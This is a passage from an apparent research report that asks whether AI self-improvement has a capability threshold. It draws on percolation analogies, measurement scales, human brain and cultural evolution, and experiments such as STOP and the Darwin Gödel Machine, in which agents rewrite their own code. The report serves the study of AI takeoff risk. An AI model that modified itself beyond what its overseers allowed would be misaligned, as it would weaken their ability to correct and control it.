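For overall capability to jump, many skills have to improve together, which could happen if they all depend on one ability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a good example, from a study of 34 models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before the change, earlier text in the prompt multiplied the probability that the models gave to the right next token by less than about 1.16. Afterwards the factor was about 1.5, regardless of the model's size. "Induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, formed at the same time. Because learning from the prompt helps with so many tasks, this change is closer to a phase transition than a jump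 on a single test is.

As of 2026, the evidence doesn't fully support either side. Some jumps are created by all-or-nothing scoring, and others are real changes in individual models. But the real ones come at random times, and the chance of success often rises smoothly with model size. The best-studied examples are also narrow skills in small models. None of these experiments measured whether a jump in ability made a model better at improving AI.

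### What would the order parameter be?

An order parameter is a quantity whose value distinguishes a system's phases. In percolation it is S, the share of nodes in the giant cluster, which is zero on one side of the threshold and positive on the other. Varying the average number of links, c, brings about the transition. Lubana and colleagues used the model's scores for grammar and for matching words as order parameters. They propose calling an ability emergent only if performance on several tasks improves together and the improvement coincides with learning an identifiable structure.

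For a self-improvement loop, the reproduction number corresponds to c. A reasonable order parameter would be the rate of progress the loop could sustain if people stopped contributing. This rate is zero if the loop would fade and positive if it would keep going. A laboratory could not easily measure it without withdrawing its researchers, although it could withdraw them from a limited part of its work.

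Intelligence has no accepted order parameter. An average score across many tests is a poor candidate, because it can rise smoothly through a transition. Another candidate, by analogy with percolation, is the share of a system's skills that it can combine freely, which would be tiny below the threshold and large above it. But someone would have to define "skill" and "combination" in a way that didn't already assume a transition. Until there is such a quantity, the idea that intelligence has a phase transition remains a comparison that no one can test.

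Another difficulty is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Ord mentions the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, which makes it a measure of capability per unit of data or computing power rather than capability itself. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart to put them.

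### Which thresholds survive a change of scale?

Chess ratings show how the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. The ratio of two players' underlying strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each year. Ord argues that it's unclear whether to call such progress linear or exponential. Both scales are natural, and both rank players in the same order.

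Some conclusions hold on either scale. Ord calls strength and Elo rating similar measures, because neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one became infinite on a certain date, so would the other.

With other measures, growth to infinity may mean very little. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 4 per cent of its tasks one year, then 3, 2, 1 and 0 per cent in the years after. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100 and then becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Similarly, the equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 give an infinite value at a black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity comes from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remains when the coordinates change.

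Ord applies this to the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon could reliably do tasks like those in METR's test, however long they were, but it could still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience. Software efficiency could also grow without limit while ability levelled off in fields where answers are hard to check.

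A change of scale also affects whether gains compound. The derivation here is new to this report, though it starts from Burtsev's model. Suppose the baseline effort of people and resources is constant and there is no delay. For each small unit of increase in capability, x, feedback raises the speed of progress by a proportion g, and difficulty lowers it by a proportion σ. Here g is the part of AI's help that reaches research. Progress in x therefore speeds up when g is greater than σ.

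Now measure the same systems on another scale, y = h(x), which rises whenever x does. The steps are:

1. The speed of y is h′(x) times the speed of x, where h′ is the slope of the new scale.
2. As x rises by a small unit, the slope changes by a proportion h″/h′, where h″ is the rate at which the slope itself changes.
3. The speed of y therefore changes by a proportion g − σ + h″/h′.

Progress in y speeds up when

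g > σ − h″/h′

If the new scale is a multiple of the old one, h″ is zero and nothing changes. If y = e^x, h″/h′ is 1 and the condition is easier to meet. In Burtsev's reference case, g is 1.5 and σ is 2 at today's level, so gains fade on his scale. On the new scale, g only has to exceed 1, so gains compound. The window in which they compound runs from 0.11 to 0.30 on his scale and from 0 to just under 0.50 on the new one. Burtsev defines x as an average of logarithms of falling costs, so a scale that undoes a logarithm isn't far-fetched.

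For any capability that keeps rising, we could also choose a scale on which progress never speeds up or slows down. If we label each level of capability with the date AI reaches it, progress is always one year per year.

The same applies to a laboratory's lead. Suppose a lucky breakthrough puts one of two identical laboratories three months ahead. Without delays, the second follows the same path three months later, so the lead stays at three months. Whether the gap in capability grows depends on how capability is measured.

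The comparison with a chain reaction is weakest on measurement, because improvements in intelligence have no natural unit. Physicists can count neutrons, so a reproduction number of 1.0006 means the same to everyone. The economists' models partly avoid this problem by counting AI researchers, but it returns once the researchers also get more intelligent.

By contrast, a point where progress stops remains one when the scale changes from x to y = h(x). If the speed of x is zero at some level, the speed of y is h′ times zero, which is also zero. If x approaches a limit, so does y, unless the new scale becomes infinite there, as tasks per mistake does when mistakes disappear. The divide between improving and getting worse also stays the same, because both scales rank systems in the same order.

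Some proposed thresholds are easier to defend than others because they don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If systems with error rates below 0.1 become more reliable when they check their own work and those above it become less reliable, that difference exists on every scale. The same is true if systems with good judgement get better as they read and those with poor judgement get worse. But if unaided systems improve on both sides of some level, with gains that shrink below it and grow above it, changing the scale could move or remove the threshold. Anyone who claims a threshold of this kind has to say why their scale is the right one, for example because it measures the cost of doing a fixed set of research tasks.

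## Does human evolution show such a threshold?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees went separate ways a few million years ago. People have since landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still forage with sticks and stones. Participants in the takeoff debate often cite this difference as evidence that intelligence has a threshold. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same basic plan.
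2. Human achievements are vastly more than three times as great.
3. So a modest change in ability had enormous results, which means that it crossed a threshold.
4. AI systems could cross a similar threshold, and their abilities would then rise just as abruptly.

### How unusual is the human brain?

Many neuroscientists long thought the human brain was exceptional because it is so large for our bodies. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues checked by reducing brains to a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting the neurons. In rodents, neurons get bigger as they get more numerous, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times as large. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel used these rules to predict what a brain of human size should contain.

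| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

By this count, the human brain is a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of its mass but contains only 19 per cent of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals.

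*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, so humans have about three times as many as either. However, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human figure could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, or 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate. By weight, the human brain is nearly four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) puts at about 400 grams.

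The counts support step 1, but they cover only large regions of the brain and can't show how the neurons connect. The prefrontal cortex's share of the neocortex is also disputed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old figures by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put it at nearly 30 per cent in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel cites later measurements that overturned the idea of an unusually large human prefrontal cortex.

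The number of neurons alone doesn't explain what an animal can do. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, and the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

Brain size had also tripled before without a comparable result. If brain size predicts neuron count in great apes as it does in other primates, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human has about three times as many as a gorilla. Gorillas don't dominate baboons as people dominate gorillas. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there may even be a "thresholding effect". This would explain why the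 later tripling mattered more, but it is a conjecture, because she counted neurons and had no comparable measure of ability.

### Size, algorithms and food

Evolving a larger brain may not have been very hard. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, our ancestors' brains grew mainly because the fast growth of the foetal brain continued into early infancy, which required changes in the activity of only a few regulating genes.

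Yudkowsky argues that because organs change size easily, humans should have evolved much sooner if all it took was enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours. He infers that most of the difference lies in better algorithms, meaning better ways for the brain to process information. That weakens step 3, because if millions of years of improvements to these algorithms separate us from chimpanzees, the change in ability may not have been modest.

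Another possible explanation for the delay is food. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a limited energy supply keeps great apes from having more neurons, and that our ancestors somehow got past this limit. If so, the delay may be due more to a shortage of calories than to the difficulty of designing a mind.

Yudkowsky also takes the growth of hominid brains as evidence that improvements in thinking did not run into sharply diminishing returns. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink, and the body could use the saved energy for its immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, and he concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. He accepts that this gives no figure for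 the returns.

The reasoning is good evidence against the view that each gain in intelligence must require exponentially more hardware than the last. But the return here is measured in surviving offspring, and other things could have raised it. Useful knowledge in the group would have given a large brain more to learn, and richer food would have made the brain's energy needs easier to meet.

Our ancestors also did not redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky sees this as a reason to expect more from AI, which could reinvest its gains in better hardware and algorithms. It also means human evolution was never a test of the self-improvement loop he is most concerned with.

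### What was natural selection selecting for?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged step 4 in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a chimpanzee slightly better at inventing technology or passing on knowledge has hardly more offspring than its neighbours, so simple changes that would greatly improve these skills could go unused for millions of years. Knowledge mostly benefits the group, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching others. When conditions changed and these skills began to lead to more offspring, they could improve quickly.

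If a breeder selects dogs for coat colour for a century and then starts selecting for speed, the dogs may suddenly get much faster. But we could infer little from that about how speed would have improved if the breeder had wanted it from the start. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements as they go.

He also argues that the human case can give only limited evidence for a threshold. Suppose that, before looking at the fossils, we gave a 25 per cent chance to Christiano's story that selection ignored these skills and then suddenly favoured them. Then, even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, the chance of a jump like the one we see was at least 25 per cent. Seeing the jump can therefore multiply the odds of a true threshold over smooth improvement by at most four, for example from even odds to four to one. The less plausible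 we find the story, the more the jump can raise those odds.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay in a live commentary, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argues that the reason for the jump doesn't matter much. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans gained a vast range of abilities at once. A brain that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build a nuclear plant. So such designs exist, and someone making small changes to a mind may come across one. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10 per cent of the impact.

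Christiano can accept that such designs exist and still expect developers to reach them early, while their systems are weak in other ways. If general ability is very useful, developers will give up speed or low cost to get it. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true", but he thinks a weak general system could soon become a strong one if developers gave it 100 times the computing power. We can't settle this by looking at human evolution, because early humans had no way to make their brains 100 times larger.

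*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's reply into two claims and attaches rough probabilities to them:

- Simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture (50 per cent).
- People will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems (30 per cent).

The main reason to doubt the second claim is that researchers overlook things too. The field of AI largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. Developers might also train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, which would select for general ability as indirectly as evolution did. Christiano's reply shows that we can't forecast AI progress directly from the fossil record, but it doesn't show that AI will improve smoothly.

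### A threshold in the group

No single person could build a nuclear plant from scratch. Step 2 compares what one chimpanzee can do with what billions of people have done by building on one another's work for thousands of years. As Yudkowsky accepts, some of the difference must come from population size and communication, and the part they explain is not evidence about individual brains.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the first species to pass on what its members learn would advance far faster than the others, even if its members were hardly cleverer than before. In most species, each brain starts almost from nothing, and what it learns is lost at death. The essay estimates that even if people preserve only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't delete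 everything a system has learned after each small change to its design, so they have no such loss to eliminate.

Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely crossed this threshold. We pass on only what we can put into words or demonstrate, while AI systems could copy complete skills from one another. He also acknowledges that most of the benefit could come from the first small amount of sharing. A thousand individuals who share 1 per cent of what they know might outcompete a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might lose to a hundred million who share 1 per cent.

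The anthropologist Joseph Henrich put a threshold of this kind into a formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He wanted to explain why Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish. His model works like this:

1. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person they know of.
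2. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, because copying is hard.
3. The results vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or insight.
4. The best of these learners becomes the model for the next generation.

The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. For the bell-like distribution that Henrich uses, the best of N learners beats the typical result by β(0.577 + ln N) on average. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

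−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

This is zero when N equals exp(α/β − 0.577). Smaller populations lose skill and larger ones gain it.

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Critical population | Change per generation with 300 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +1.3β | +2.5β |
| 7 | 616 | −0.7β | +0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −2.7β | −1.5β |

The threshold is a number of people, but it depends on their ability. A group of 300 accumulates skill only if α/β is below about 6.3. If people became slightly better at imitation and the ratio fell from 6.5 to 6, the group would start gaining skill instead of losing it. A small change in the brain could then have large results, as step 3 requires, without making anyone much better at solving problems alone. Changing the scale used to measure skill can't remove this threshold, because it separates losing skill from gaining it.

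Gains above the threshold don't compound, though. With a constant population, skill rises by the same amount in every generation, and doubling the population adds only about 0.7β to that amount. Compounding requires feedback, such as better tools feeding more people, who then produce better tools.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size has the effect the model predicts only under implausible conditions, such as everyone learning from the most skilled person around, whereas many people learn mainly from their parents. They also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic records don't fit the prediction. Henrich and colleagues replied the same year that models with other learning rules give similar results. They added that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges ideas, so counting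 one local group can miss some of those people, but Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded.

Some of the best evidence for Henrich's side is Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's 2010 comparison of traditional fishing equipment in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. This supports an effect of population on technology, but a smooth increase would produce the same pattern as a threshold. Evidence for a critical population would have to show similar groups losing skills below some size and gaining them above it. Tasmania is the best-known possible example, but archaeologists still dispute whether its people lost the skill of fishing or gave it up for better food.

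### Culture and brains together

Henrich's model leaves the brain unchanged, but *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, lets brains and culture evolve together. Its simulated individuals can learn by themselves or from others. A larger brain is harder to maintain but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps the individual survive and the group grow. Members of a larger group then have more to learn from each other, which can make still larger brains worth maintaining.

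This loop takes off only along what they call a narrow pathway. It requires accurate copying, ancestors who were already fairly good at learning by themselves, an environment where knowledge is very useful, and a mating system in which a few individuals don't have most of the offspring. So the loop has a threshold, but there is no single level of intelligence at which every species would cross it, because a species with the same brain might take off in a rich environment but not in a poor one. The model shows that such a loop could explain human evolution, but it doesn't establish that it does.

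Accurate copying matters so much because errors add up. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland in which raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 per cent doubles how long the skill survives as it passes between individuals. This effect is steep but has no threshold by itself. A threshold appears if we suppose that each skilled individual has 1.08 pupils on average. Each then leaves 0.97 skilled successors at 90 per cent accuracy, so the skill dies out, but 1.03 at 95 per cent, so it spreads.

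### What bees and chimpanzees can learn

Two experiments from 2024 suggest that at least some nonhuman animals can learn from others what they couldn't invent alone. This counts against the idea that human success began when our ancestors first gained this ability.

Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push a blue tab aside before they could push a red one to reach a sugar solution. Colonies without a trained bee had the box for up to 24 days, and no bee opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. They then paired 15 untrained bees with these demonstrators, and five learned the whole sequence without receiving the extra reward.

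Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar test with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, pull a drawer open, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

People supplied the invention in both experiments, so neither shows animals building up improvements by themselves. But the experiments do rule out the simplest version of the cultural threshold, because bumblebees can pass on a behaviour that their colony probably wouldn't have discovered, yet they have had no takeoff like the human one.

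Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman propose a different dividing line in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024). They argue that animal traditions can also accumulate changes but run into limits, whereas human culture seems able to accumulate them indefinitely. They suggest this is because people can plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. This would be a more robust kind of threshold than a change in speed, because a culture that has stopped accumulating changes looks stalled on almost any scale of measurement. It is harder to confirm, however, because a culture that has not yet reached its limit looks the same as one that has none.

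### How much can one case show?

Only a species that has crossed whatever threshold exists will ask how it got there. We would observe our own success whether it was nearly inevitable or a fluke that happened on one planet in a billion, so we can't infer from our existence how easily intelligence takes off. Our existence can show that a takeoff is possible, and we can still learn about its timing from fossils.

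We also chose human evolution because it is the most dramatic example available. Brains tripled between baboons and gorillas too, but people don't usually cite that as evidence about takeoff. A fair test would need several lineages whose ability rose past the supposed threshold, and a record of what happened to each. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, but they are a poor independent test because they interbred with our ancestors and died out.

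The timing doesn't suggest that people began advancing rapidly as soon as they became capable. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools over 3.3 million years. The earliest tools took between two and four steps, and the number had risen to only about seven after well over two million years. Methods with up to 18 steps appeared around 600,000 years ago. Fossils from Morocco show that people who looked much like us lived about 300,000 years ago, yet farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For most of our species' history, there was hardly any visible change from one century to the next.

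Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what such delays mean. Yudkowsky points out that 10,000 years is very short by evolutionary standards, so he expects the corresponding period for AI to last perhaps a month. That conversion assumes that AI development relates to some slower process as culture relates to genes. Counting rounds of learning gives a different result. At 25 years per generation, about 11,500 generations passed between the Moroccan fossils and the first farms. The same number of rounds of AI improvement would take 31 years at one round per day, or 16 months at one round per hour.

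## Do AI systems fail to improve themselves below some level and succeed above it?

Human evolution happened only once, but researchers can run a self-improvement loop many times with different AI models. If there is a capability threshold, the loop should stop producing gains or make the models worse when it starts with weak models, but strong models should keep improving.

Most experiments so far measure whether a round of self-improvement makes a system better or worse, and few measure whether each gain leads to a larger one. A system has to get better before its gains can compound, so finding a level above which self-improvement helps rather than harms would establish only part of a capability threshold.

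### A program that improves programs

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, an early test, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a program, so they ran it on its own code, then ran the new version on itself in the next round.

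An improver was scored on the programs it wrote for a puzzle about ten-bit strings. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and some labels are wrong. The program has to learn from labelled strings and then label new ones.

Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 per cent or more.

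GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at improving the improver, even though the original improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65 per cent) than with GPT-4 (61 per cent). The GPT-4 score was lower mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complicated programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but it implemented them badly. In one case, it proposed replacing random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to short puzzle solutions but damaged the longer improver.

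The difference in sign matters because the loop repeats. After 20 rounds, a system that improves by 5 per cent a round is 2.7 times as good as at the start, and one that improves by 2 per cent a round is 1.5 times as good, so both improve. If the second instead gets 2 per cent worse each round, it ends up a third worse than it began. If there is a threshold between the two systems, we would expect this pattern, with one improving and the other getting worse. Whether a system gets better or worse also doesn't depend on the scale of measurement.

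Three models aren't enough to locate a threshold or to tell whether the effect of a round goes from negative to positive suddenly or gradually. The comparison also covers only a few rounds, so we can't tell whether GPT-4's gains would have grown with more rounds.

GPT-4 found improvements that were also useful on other problems. Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver from after the fourth round on five other problems, and it beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The language model itself stayed the same throughout.

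### Can a model recognise its own good answers?

The improver could score every program by running it. Often there is no such test, and a model has to judge its own work.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can gain this way. They had models answer each question 128 times and grade their own answers, then threw out the answers with low grades. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 50 per cent of all a model's answers are right and 60 per cent of the remaining ones are right, the gap is ten points. Training on the remaining answers can pass this gain on to the model's next version, but if the gap is zero or negative, there is no gain to pass on.

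On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues report that some small models had no positive gap with almost any method of grading. These included a version of Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Medium-sized and large models did have a gap when they explained their grades. With some methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily rather than suddenly with the computing power used to train the model. Even the lack of a gap in small models is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives the smallest Qwen-2 a gap of 3.4 points when it simply marks answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 2.4 points for the largest.

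The results on small sudoku puzzles look more like a threshold.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy of all answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | +17.0 |

Checking a sudoku solution is much easier than finding one, but Song and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with it because checking still takes some reasoning, and because models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus. The largest model tested is ten times the size of the next, so the gap could have grown gradually at sizes between the two.

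When Song and colleagues repeated the procedure with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate regardless of size. One likely cause is that the models' answers became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to produce one within many, probably because it had discarded some rare correct answers that it failed to identify as correct.

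Better models also write answers that are harder to check. For any given grader, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers improved, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. So when a model improves, it becomes a better grader, but its own answers also become harder to grade.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review a single answer and try again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent after two reviews, and Llama-2's from 62 to 36.5 per cent. The models corrected some wrong answers but changed more right answers to wrong ones, because they couldn't tell which were right. When Huang and colleagues used the known solutions to stop the reviews as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent.

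GPT-4 made its improver better when it could test the results, but made its answers worse when it had only its own evaluation of them. If there is a threshold, its position therefore depends on the available checks as well as on the model.

In a 2026 paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues still cite the result by Huang and colleagues as a limit on "contemporary" models. But Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and developers have since trained models to check their work and change course as they reason. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason before answering no longer had a related weakness, which was to make more mistakes after seeing earlier ones. Nobody seems to have repeated Huang and colleagues' test on the leading reasoning models of 2026, so it's unclear how much of their result still holds.

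*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes a "capability threshold" for models that learn from their own feedback. A model with 1 billion parameters failed to improve by revising its answers and often turned correct solutions into wrong ones. Models with 12 billion or more parameters used feedback better and came closer to the results of training with known solutions.

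The position of this threshold depends on the task. One test used logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters could teach itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people but struggled to work up to those with six to eight. *On the Generalization Gap* also mentions studies in which models with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved themselves. The threshold seems to depend more on what each model can check than on a general level of intelligence.

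### Four habits of reasoning

Even with a reliable outside check, some models gain much more than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, under the same reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. The task was Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

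Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four habits:

- **Verification** means checking intermediate results.
- **Backtracking** means giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting** means breaking the problem into smaller steps.
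- **Backward chaining** means working back from the target.

Qwen showed these habits before training, and Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

The researchers then gave Llama a little extra training on worked examples that showed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or beat Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length that contained only placeholder text left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer responses alone weren't enough.

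Adding the habits changed the outcome, so they were a causal factor. But this doesn't make them a capability threshold, because both models improved and differed only in how much. A general measure of capability also wouldn't have predicted the difference, since the models had similar sizes and starting scores. Even Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked. The result shows that the lack of something small can prevent a large gain, and that developers who know what to look for can add it.

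### How good does the checker have to be?

Developers increasingly train models on material that other models produced. If they do this repeatedly without filtering, rare material disappears and mistakes build up, which researchers call model collapse.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a checker has to be to prevent it. In the simplest version of their model, an AI system labels examples as one of two types and gets a fraction p of them wrong. A checker keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, and a new model learns from what is left. They prove that, with unlimited data, the new model learns the task perfectly if p is below

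p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above it.

The checker keeps right labels in proportion to (1−p)φ and wrong ones in proportion to pψ. These amounts are equal at p = p*, so the new model succeeds as long as p is below p*, where most of its training labels are right. The values in the table are calculated from the formula.

| Checker | Right labels kept (φ) | Wrong labels kept (ψ) | Error rate it can handle (p*) |
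|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the first system gets 60 per cent of its labels wrong. Its successor learns the opposite of the truth if nothing checks the labels, but becomes perfect if the weak checker removes half the mistakes. A small difference in quality can determine whether the process succeeds or fails, as in von Neumann's scheme for building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

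The transition is this sharp only because of the assumptions of unlimited data and two labels. With unlimited data, random mistakes average out, so a majority of 51 per cent has the same effect on training as a majority of 99 per cent. With only two labels, every mistake gives the same wrong answer. If mistakes were spread over many answers, the right one could still be the most common even when most answers were wrong.

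With limited data, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy improved gradually with the quality of the checker. They trained a network on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, then trained new networks on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a checker, the new networks did worse than the original, even with the most data. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. As the checker improved, accuracy rose steadily and passed the original network's at a p* of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues consider this close to their prediction, but the original network got only about 20 per cent of its answers right, so the formula would put the transition at about 0.8.

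The original network also often produced a right answer but failed to rate it as the most likely. When it produced 50 candidate answers to a problem, at least one was right 60 per cent of the time, but the one it rated as most likely was right only 19 per cent of the time.

A model that is better at a task isn't always better at choosing training data for it, so we can't assume that the next model in a series will choose better than the last. In another experiment, Llama-2 summarised news articles, and either Llama-2 or Llama-3 chose which summaries to use for further training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but its choices helped little more than random ones, while Llama-2's choices produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues think Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from.

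### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

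1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the agent study its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have it edit its own code to add the feature.
4. Test the new agent and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score badly, because a later change might build on them. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

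After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Some of these changes also worked with a newer model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

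In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements never fed back into the agent making them. The gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that improving the improver helps, but it doesn't show that gains compound, because a loop with a reproduction number of 0.5 would also beat a system with no feedback.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's published scores don't establish whether its gains grew from round to round. On SWE-bench, the gains were uneven and averaged less than 0.4 percentage points per round. The paper leaves open whether the system would keep improving in a longer run. A single run took about two weeks.

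Percentage scores are also a poor way to look for compounding. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if quality can't exceed 1 and every round improves it, the gains add up to a finite total. This follows from the measure and holds for any agent. Near the top of such a scale, a tiny gain in accuracy can let a system finish much longer tasks.

The language model stayed fixed throughout the experiment, which limited how much the agents could gain by improving how they used it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hoped that future versions would rewrite their own training code and produce a new model, but they left this out because training is expensive. Changes around a fixed model can still matter. In an example from *Audit the Scaffold*, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and can then check repairs that it couldn't check before. A better checker of this kind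 could turn harm into benefit without making the model more capable.

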